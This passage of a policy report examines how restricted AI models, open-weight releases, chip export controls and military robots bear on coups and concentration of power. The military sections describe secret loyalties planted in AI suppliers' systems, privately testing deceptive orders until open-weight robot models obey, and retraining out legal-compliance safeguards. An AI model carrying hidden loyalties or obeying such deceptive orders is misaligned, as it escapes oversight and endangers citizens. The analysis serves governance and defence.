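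Other critics objected to the choice of partners. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic warned big companies about Mythos* complains that Anthropic invited only companies that profit from AI, and no civil society groups or labour unions. That is slightly unfair, because one partner, the Linux Foundation, is a nonprofit, and unions don't maintain critical code that Mythos could repair. But a union or a civil liberties group could have helped decide who got access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains more broadly that a handful of private companies are deciding who can work at the frontier.

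The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that governments and companies fund access restrictions but underfund work to make systems harder to attack. Glasswing partly answers this criticism, since its purpose was to repair software. Whether it could repair enough depended on how long the restriction would remain useful.

### From a barrier to a head start

Restricting a model like Mythos only delays wider access to its capabilities, because open-weight developers are a few months behind. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

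The measured lag of four to seven months, counted from 7 April, would put an equivalent open model between early August and early November 2026. These dates are rough, and in July Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at hacking.

A longer lag before a capability reaches the public lets more organisations repair their systems, but it also gives insiders, such as an executive or a favoured official, longer to use that capability before others can. A developer can renew that head start by restricting access to a more capable model. By October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved users, so even if open models had matched the April version, the company would still have been choosing who got the better model.

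### How much can defenders fix in time?

Suppose defenders fix flaws at a steady pace and would need *T* months to fix them all. If an open model matches the restricted one after *L* months, defenders will have fixed *L* ÷ *T* of the flaws by then, up to 100%.

| Time needed to fix everything | Share fixed with a 4-month lag | Share fixed with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |
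| 6 months | 67% | 100% |
| 12 months | 33% | 58% |
| 24 months | 17% | 29% |

If the developer spends the first month choosing and vetting users, the shares in the 12-month row fall to 25% and 50%.

The actual figures for open-source software are worse than most of those in the table. Anthropic (2026) says on its public dashboard that by 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 (12%). At that average pace of about 90 a month, patching all 5,087 would take more than four and a half years.

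That projection is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and patching has sped up. Earlier figures cited by the Atlantic Council showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. The share had doubled by November even though the number of reports had tripled. The dashboard also covers flaws found by other Claude models, some before April.

The counts are uncertain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger when the dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), some totals fell in November because the company found duplicate reports and stopped counting them. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers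 gave those ratings to only 51.3%. There are therefore probably fewer dangerous flaws still open than the raw count suggests.

Too few people are available to fix the flaws that AI finds, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers were taking two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. A head start of a few months therefore mostly helps organisations that already have staff, and may be far too short for a volunteer project. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, which pay for the use of Claude but not for maintainers' time.

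Fixing the most important flaws first would help. Suppose 400 of the 5,087 affected the systems a plotter would most want to enter, such as military networks, government communications and AI companies' own servers. At 90 a month, repairing those 400 would take about four and a half months, which is within a seven-month lag but not a four-month one. This estimate is optimistic, because each project has its own maintainers and nobody can assign them all to the same 400 flaws.

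The share of flaws fixed also overstates how safe a system is. An attacker may need only one remaining flaw, and a published patch can reveal a flaw to attackers before users install the patch, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

### Releasing weights in tiers

Developers of open-weight models can create a head start too, by publishing in stages. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a tiered system for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Developers would open a model only as far as they could show was safe:

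- Most models would remain free for anyone to download.
- If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict patient data in this way.
- Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without them.

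Verified downloads are the weakest of these controls, because one leaked copy has the same effect as a public release.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 has six stages. The developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates whether the risk is acceptable, reduces it, and assigns responsibility for oversight. At each stage, Tse and colleagues replace steps that assume the developer keeps control of the model after release.

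Setting thresholds means considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how much harm society could absorb. An open-weight model crosses a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't intervene after release. In the analysis stage, developers fine-tune their own model as an attacker would, then compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere. They use this evaluation to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers publish green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones.

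These zones measure only the danger of releasing a model. Tse and colleagues count a wider distribution of power as a benefit of openness and ask developers to weigh it, but they set no threshold for when keeping a model closed becomes too dangerous.

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, whose developer, Z.ai, co-wrote the framework. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes delay a release for safety. The staged release did not keep the model's hacking ability from the public, since the attacks on Firefox came later.

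### A developer that ignores the tiers

Both schemes are largely voluntary, and a developer in another country can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues admit that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their example is from 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks, although those benchmarks didn't measure that danger.

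The release of Kimi K3 shows how little foreign governments can do to stop a developer from publishing weights. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported that K3's safeguards were weak, but Moonshot published the weights anyway, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A careful developer might also have released a model with K3's modest hacking scores, but neither institute could have stopped Moonshot even if K3 had been as good at hacking as Mythos.

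Defenders' head start ends when the first developer publishes an equivalent model, even if others wait longer. Suppose Z.ai could match a restricted model after five months but waits two more for safety reasons. If a developer outside the scheme is ready after six months and publishes at once, Z.ai's two-month wait gives defenders only one extra month. If the other developer is also ready after five months, defenders gain no extra time.

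Tiered release can work only if almost every developer near the frontier takes part. This may be feasible, because only a handful of companies publish models at that level. China's proposed export licences could force its own developers to delay release, though the Chinese government would then control access.

### Who should choose the users?

If the only aim is to protect software, it makes sense to give access first, as Anthropic did, to organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Spreading power requires choosing organisations for their ability to check the power of others. A small country's parliament, constitutional court or election authority serves far fewer than 100 million people, but someone plotting to seize power would have good reason to break into its systems. An opposition party may maintain no important software, but it needs strategic advice as good as the government's.

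Neither the developer nor the head of state should decide alone who gets access, since someone plotting to seize power could be in either office. They currently share this decision. Anthropic selects the users and has worked with the US government on extending Glasswing, and in June 2026 a US order cut off access to two of Anthropic's models.

In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. To spread power, the body would need members whom neither the company nor the executive branch could dismiss, including opposition legislators, independent auditors, open-source maintainers and representatives of allied countries. It would publish its criteria for access and give reasons when it refused an applicant. The developer could still suspend a user it caught attacking someone,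 but the body would quickly review the decision. The body would also need legal authority, or a contract that the developer couldn't cancel at will.

A committee like this could easily be slow. If it took a month to agree on a list of users, that would use up a quarter of a four-month head start, so the committee would have to choose most of the users before the next model was ready.

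## Chips, chip factories and electricity

A developer that has published its weights can no longer choose who uses them, because anyone can copy the files almost for free. But every user still needs chips, and very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Vinicius Santana Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* builds on a 2024 argument by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others that compute is a good place to intervene because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny it to people. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The right chokepoints depend on what a control is for and how quickly it has to work.

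### From lithography machines to power stations

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines for it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make nearly all leading AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's weights while the model runs. Three companies make almost all of that memory.

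Data centres are less concentrated, but most of the capacity is still in two countries. Gomes cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) China's share is hard to know, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals. Gomes also cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud sites in 39 countries, only 30 of which had sites offering GPUs.

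| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Who could cut off supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | All sales | The Dutch government, often under US pressure |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC | Nearly all | Taiwan, and the US through its rules on American technology |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | South Korea and the US |
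| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of tracked capacity at the end of 2025 | The owners, and the governments where they operate |
| Electricity | Many local utilities | No worldwide leader | Each country's government or grid operator |

Controls near the top of the table work slowly. If ASML stopped selling machines to a country, that country's factories would make fewer advanced chips in later years, but chips already installed would keep running. Cutting the power to a data centre stops the models running there at once. A coup may be over in days, so only controls at the last two stages could affect one already under way, but a head of state may control both stages.

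### What chip controls can do

Governments can use chips to limit who trains new models, to limit how many copies of a model anyone runs, and to check what large sites are doing.

Training is the easiest use of chips to limit, because a developer needs many thousands of them wired together for weeks or months. Publishing one model's weights doesn't give anyone the hardware to train its successor. But as with tiered release, a control on training has to cover almost every developer that would publish weights. It also worsens the balance of power, because slowing open developers lengthens the time in which a closed company has the best capabilities to itself.

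Limiting how many copies of a model an operator can run still matters after the model's weights are released, especially for jobs that need many copies, such as watching a whole population. This limit is harder to enforce than a limit on training, because separate copies don't need to be connected to one another. An operator with 500 chips in each of ten buildings would struggle to train a large model, but could run about 250 copies of Kimi K3 across all ten, as many as on 5,000 chips in one building.

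Inspectors, or the chips themselves, could verify how much computing a site had done without restricting anyone's access to it. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. One copy of K3 on 20 chips would need only 28 kilowatts, which an office building could supply. As with cloud rental records, the amount of computing wouldn't show what the computing was used for.

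### American chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed how strict its controls are several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of certain model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell two weaker chips, the H20 and MI308, to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

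The US government loosened its chip export rules further in January 2026. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that officials would now consider sales of two stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, case by case instead of refusing them by default. The sales carry a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires buyers to screen their customers and an independent laboratory to test each shipment. Applicants must list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or any of several other countries.

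Officials have been stricter about Chinese companies that buy chips outside China. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The guidance confirmed that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it is located.

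Until November, Chinese companies could rent chips that they couldn't buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing over the internet was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips that no supplier could lawfully ship to China. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the administration acted by regulation.

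### The remote-access rule

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. The rule also covers chips already abroad when their use changes. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

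"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is about 750 H100s, enough to run 37 copies of K3. Those copies could work on nearly 2,400 jobs at once, at the 64 jobs per copy that AMD's settings allow.

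That is far too little to train a leading model but plenty for a small intelligence unit. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, which makes it hard to assemble a large training run from small rentals. Data centres running independent copies of a model may not be counted together. Morrison Foerster's description suggests that a company could rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites without a licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm has also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

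The US remote-access rule does not restrict plotters in countries that aren't under an arms embargo, and it wasn't designed to. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping foreign customers from getting around existing chip restrictions. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

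### Smuggling

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had shut down a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips over about eight months. Gomes notes that the smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough to run 250 copies of K3.

A larger case is still open. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of publishing details of their investigation into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the inquiry is criminal and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American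 and Singaporean officials inspected a site together in 2025. Singapore's police have found no offence, though investigations continue. More than two years of work by the two governments has not established what happened to the chips.

Smugglers may have moved far more chips than the known cases account for. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If that figure covers the power of whole data centres and all the chips were H100s, there would be about 1.1 million of them, close to what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The network that smuggled $160 million worth would account for about 0.5% of that total. This is one firm's estimate, and the conversion is crude because newer chips do more work per watt. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, smugglers would have moved enough chips to run thousands of copies of the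 best open models.

Buyers who rely on smuggled chips still pay more for them and find it harder to build one huge cluster. Smuggling therefore undermines a limit on running copies of a model sooner than a limit on training.

### What weakens the chokepoint

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) contrasts two pictures of AI. In "Big Compute", a few companies train large closed models in highly visible data centres. Regulators have few companies to watch, can use training compute to predict which models will be dangerous, and can find the hardware. In "Proliferation", models are smaller and often open-weight, people improve them after release, and developers can train them undetected on scattered machines. Rules designed for Big Compute would then miss much of the AI development that matters.

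Cheaper training is the most measurable part of his argument. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves every 8.4 months, which is about a 140-fold fall over five years. Gomes cites hardware costs falling by about 30% a year, which makes the same computing roughly six times cheaper over the same period. Together these cut the cost of training about 840-fold, close to the thousandfold fall in five years that Kembery takes from a report by the Center for a New American Security. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.4-month estimate runs from 5.3 to 13 months, so better algorithms alone could reduce the compute needed by anything from 25-fold to 2,500-fold over five years.

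This undermines laws with fixed thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the computation required halves every 8.4 months, a developer could produce the same ability with 10²⁵ operations after 28 months, and the presumption would no longer cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to deal with many more developers, most of them harmless.

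Smaller models similarly weaken limits on how many copies someone can run, since each copy needs fewer chips. But the best open models are still large. K3 needs a rack of expensive hardware, which fits Kembery's Big Compute scenario better than Proliferation. So far, Proliferation describes older capabilities well and the newest ones badly. Chip controls remain mostly effective for work that needs the best model or a very large number of copies, but lose most of their effect on tasks that a year-old model can do on a single graphics card.

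Chip rules cannot undo downloads that people have already made. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. It concludes that export controls can delay a rival but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get round any single point of control, and recommends several layers of control, including limits on training and on access to running models.

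Both are mainly concerned with competition between countries. A delay can be more useful against a coup, but only if somebody uses the time. A plotter who gets enough chips a year late may then face institutions that have spent the year preparing.

### Who gains from holding the chokepoint

A control that denies chips to a terrorist group or a hostile army also gives someone the power to decide who is denied chips. In the United States, the executive branch holds most of that power. BIS states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule. The rule took effect the day it was published, with public comments to follow. This is lawful and common for national security rules, but it gave Congress and the public little chance to change the rule beforehand.

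The order against Anthropic showed how abruptly officials can use export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had for years taken the view that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export.

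The administration lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while customers could get similar capabilities elsewhere. An article in Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust abroad. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models.

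Open weights protect those customers from an order like the one in June, but not from a refusal to sell chips. A customer that leaves Anthropic for an open model will probably run it on Nvidia chips.

Companies gain from the chokepoint too. The remote-access rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks traders there divert them to China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are largely exempt. A Malaysian cloud company must now wait for a licence that Microsoft doesn't need, which favours the firms that already own most of the world's AI compute. Chip suppliers can also cut off customers on their own initiative. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before the US government spoke publicly about the case. It had good reason to, but a supplier with so few competitors could do the same to a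 customer it merely disliked.

| Who is seeking power | What chip controls can do |
|---|---|
| A private group | Prevent a very large operation, but not one that needs a few dozen rented chips |
| A foreign government | Slow its training and limit its copies, less so as its own chipmakers improve |
| The head of an AI company | Restrain the company if a government or cloud provider is willing to act |
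| A military official | Very little, because the army already has its equipment |
| The head of the state that runs the controls | Nothing, since the officials in charge answer to that leader |

Export controls apply mainly at the border, so an American president can't use them to stop an American newspaper from buying a server. But controls built into the chips could apply to every user, including domestic ones.

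### A plan to share control

Gomes proposes such controls as an alternative to restricting open-weight releases, and tries to stop any one country or company from owning the controls. He starts from FlexHEG, a design that would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The processor could confirm that a training run had stayed below a certain size without revealing the model or the data. Different parties, from the chip's owner to a group of states, could set the rules.

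He suggests beginning with three rules:

- Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- The most powerful models would run only as registered copies, which nobody could duplicate secretly.
- Chips would report at regular intervals that they were following the rules. A chip that failed to do so would lose some of its capability but would not shut down.

An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set standards, make routine checks and investigate anomalies. Regional authorities, perhaps under the African Union or ASEAN, would verify the chips' reports so that richer countries didn't do all the checking.

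Registration is hard to apply to open-weight models, because a downloaded file carries no registration and its owner could run it on chips without the new processor. Existing secure hardware can't solve this yet, because most of it protects CPUs, and GPUs ran models about 12 times as fast on average in the tests that Gomes cites.

Gomes accepts that older chips will stay outside the system for years, but argues that their share will shrink as new ones arrive, much as cars that needed leaded petrol disappeared. If the world's compute triples every year and every new chip has the extra processor, the old chips' share of that compute will fall to a third after one year and a ninth after two. But the old chips would still exist. As many as 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, enough for about 800,000 copies of K3 at 20 chips per copy. The plan could therefore take much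 longer to limit who runs current models than to reveal who is training the next one.

### Would the remedies work?

Gomes cites Jai Vipra's warning that governments could abuse such controls to shut down computing they found inconvenient, and Heim's point that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off switch. His main remedy for abuse is joint authorisation, in which a restriction would take effect only if several parties signed it cryptographically, just as arming some nuclear weapons takes more than one person.

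How well this works depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Suppose seven parties share control and any action needs five signatures. If signatures are needed to restrict chips, three parties can block the restriction, so a leader planning a coup needs only two allies besides their own government. If signatures are needed to keep chips running, three parties can cut off an innocent country by refusing to sign. Changing the number of signatures required reduces one risk but increases another. If four are required, blocking either action takes four parties, but four are also enough to restrict a country that has done nothing wrong.

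Under the plan, restrictions need joint approval, but a chip also loses capability if the responsible authority doesn't verify its regular report. An authority could therefore punish a country by refusing to verify its chips' reports. To prevent this, the routine checks would also need joint approval, which would be slow for millions of chips unless the parties automated the checks.

Open standards would let several manufacturers build compatible chips, so no single vendor would control the only way to comply, but they wouldn't create another chipmaker like TSMC. Gomes would also let manufacturers keep their internal designs private, which makes it harder for outsiders to find a backdoor. Public inspection of the whole design seems more important than commercial secrecy when the mechanism could slow computers around the world.

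Expiry dates would force governments to renew the rules periodically, which helps remove rules that have outlived their purpose. But a leader who controls the legislature can renew them, and the mechanism stays in the chip after a rule lapses, so a new government could write a new rule for it the next day. An expiry date would offer more protection if the processor permanently lost its ability to restrict the chip unless the parties renewed it, though that would also remove the safeguard against everyone else.

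Gomes also wants tamper-evident logs of every action and formal seats for civil society groups, which could read the logs and challenge decisions before an independent body. These measures would make it much harder to abuse power secretly, but they would do less to stop a leader who no longer cared whether the abuse was seen.

The military is the hardest case. For military systems that never connect to a network, Gomes proposes chip licences that work offline and need periodic renewal. Governments would probably demand longer licences or a complete exemption, because their generals would not want foreign officials to decide whether a weapon keeps working. Outside control would then be weakest over the chips that a head of state would most need for a coup. Shared authority over the off switch could give real protection to a country that rents its computing from abroad. It would give Americans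 less protection from their own president, whose government has most of the world's AI data centres on its territory and could order their operators to ignore the international body.

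## Drones, robots and the people who enforce orders

Control of armed force is the safeguard that open models change least. To hold a capital, a new ruler needs people or machines to guard ministries, close roads and arrest opponents. Anyone with a suitable chip can run a model that chooses targets, writes orders and fakes messages, but people or machines still have to carry out the orders. Publishing a model's weights spreads the ability to plan without giving anyone more soldiers, vehicles or weapons.

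Guarding 30 buildings around the clock, with 20 guards at each and three shifts a day, takes 1,800 people. Plotters have taken over countries with far fewer, in some cases ten or sixty soldiers, because everyone else stood aside. Davidson told Filan that plotters often call the senior commanders together, announce that all of them have already agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A model could help a plotter prepare for that meeting, but it would help much less if the commanders' units then refused to move.

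### When soldiers refuse

In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, who formally commanded the army, the police and the security service. On 19 August the group announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and sent thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow.

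The plotters had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, and he reached the Russian parliament building and denounced the coup from on top of a tank. Some tank crews joined him, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, with the KGB's Alpha Group in the lead. Its officers thought they could take the building, but only by killing a great many civilians, and they refused. Army commanders also held their units back. The next day the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

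Participants' accounts differ on who refused first, and on whether the officers acted from principle or because they suspected the plotters were losing. If Naunihal Singh is right that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win, the two motives are hard to separate. Yeltsin's defiance showed officers that the outcome was still undecided, and each refusal made it safer for others to refuse.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders is an unreliable check on power. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though few took place in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal.

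### What autonomous weapons would change

A fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each step. Existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If robots replaced the operators without also having to obey the law, no one would be left to refuse an illegal order. Davidson thinks current US law might allow the military to program robots to obey only the commander-in-chief.

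Robots trained to refuse illegal orders might still be easier to fool than people. The officers in Moscow could see the crowd and hear the news, but a robot may have only the information its commanders give it. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader could give robots false information about recent events, or justify a coup with a legal loophole that human soldiers wouldn't take seriously.

Open weights could help a plotter find a deceptive order that robots will obey. Sounding out human officers is dangerous, because any of them may report the conversation. But someone with a copy of the model that controls the robots can test thousands of versions of an order in private and then use one that works. A head of state could probably do this with a closed model too, but if the robots run an open-weight model, a colonel or a foreign intelligence service could also do it on rented chips.

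Auditors could run the same tests without the army's permission. However, they would be testing the published version, and the army may have retrained its copy.

### Rules for military AI

Davidson and colleagues want to prevent any one person from directing enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way is to keep the ordinary chain of command and put each junior officer in charge of a few machines, so that a general can use a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let machines act in large groups but require several people to approve their orders, possibly with a court that can veto unlawful ones.

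Putting junior officers in charge of robots restores only part of the old check. Suppose an army replaces 10,000 soldiers with 10,000 robots under 100 officers, and a plotter needs to control a tenth of the force. The plotter has to win over 10 people instead of 1,000.

Buying military AI from several independent suppliers limits the damage if one of them has planted a secret loyalty in its systems. That protection fails if all the suppliers build on the same model, so Davidson and colleagues want the models to come from different developers too. Open-weight models give an army more choice, but its contractors may all pick the best free one. An army that adapts a downloaded model itself also has no supplier that could object, as Anthropic did to the Pentagon.

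Military AI should also obey the law and refuse orders to break it. More tentatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against a domestic uprising. An army that holds the weights can train either restriction out of the model. To detect this, overseers could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and check regularly that it hasn't changed, a measure Davidson and colleagues recommend for AI companies. This works for both open and closed models, provided inspectors can access the machines.

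Both the legislature and the executive should oversee AI weapons, and many independent teams should test the weapons before the army deploys them. Each weapon should also have a human-controlled remote off-switch that works even if the model misbehaves.

| Rule | Does it still bind an army that runs an open model itself? |
|---|---|
| Buy from several independent suppliers | Partly. A law can still require different models, but the army no longer needs any company's consent |
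| Let no one person command enough machines for a coup | Yes, because the rule concerns who can give orders, whatever the model |
| Train military AI to obey the law | Weakly, because the army can retrain the model |
| Use no autonomous weapons against citizens | Yes as a law, weakly as something trained into the model |
| Have several bodies oversee the systems | Yes, if they can inspect the version in use |
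| Fit off-switches that don't depend on the model | Yes, though whoever controls the switches gains power |

A government at war, or afraid of one, could ignore all of these rules so as not to fall behind.

### How many machines there are

Ukraine makes far more military drones than the United States. Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026) cites Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's main drone-buying programme. He expects Ukraine to produce six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month. His programme will have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027, which is about 12 days of Ukrainian production.

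Other estimates of Ukraine's drone output vary widely. A NATO deputy commander put it at five million for 2026, according to Novelly's *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (2026). President Zelensky says it is ten million a year, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). The counts may cover different types of drone.

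China dominates the supply of drone parts. It has about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones (those with several propellers), including components, according to *Drones*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI (Tollast, 2025). China also dominates production of the permanent magnets in their motors.

Ukraine has been reducing its dependence on Chinese drone parts. The share of its imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the beginning of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to Kullab's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026). The true fall is probably smaller, because many parts that arrive from Poland and the Czech Republic are likely to be Chinese.

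Humanoid robots are much scarcer. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The sources agree more closely on China's share of the world total. The industry body puts it at 97%, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives almost the same figure. Fortune (2026) reports that the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, while the Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000.

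Nobody could stage a coup with these robots. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. But shipments are growing fast. If they reached 50,000 in 2026 and then tripled every year, they would pass a million in 2029.

### Is production a real chokepoint?

The recent record suggests that small drones can be produced in large numbers at low cost. Tollast reports that Russia and Ukraine together went from using tens of thousands of drones a month in 2022 to hundreds of thousands a month in 2024, and that some models cost only several hundred dollars.

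China tried to restrict the supply during that time. *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Chinese limits from September 2024 on exports of motors, flight controllers, cameras and other parts to both countries. Kullab reports that these controls caused delays, raised costs and pushed Ukrainian companies towards intermediaries, but didn't stop the flow of parts. *Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones* (Bellini, 2026) reports that Chinese electronics and engines still reach Russian and Iranian weapons programmes despite American sanctions.

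Some parts are harder to replace. Ukraine needs about four million thermal sensors a year for its drone cameras, according to a manufacturer Kullab interviewed, while Europe makes about 600,000. Another executive estimated that giving up Chinese parts entirely could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. China could therefore seriously damage a country fighting a long war by withholding parts.

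A coup would need far fewer drones. A thousand at $500 each would cost half a million dollars, and Ukraine makes that many in about an hour and a half. Limits on parts are unlikely to stop a well-funded group from getting that many.

Small attack drones can kill a minister or destroy a vehicle, but they are a poor substitute for soldiers because they can't search a house or guard a prisoner. Most of those in Metz's figures are first-person-view drones, which a human pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. A leader who wanted to use thousands of them at once would need many pilots, any of whom could refuse. Better software could remove that protection by letting one person direct many drones.

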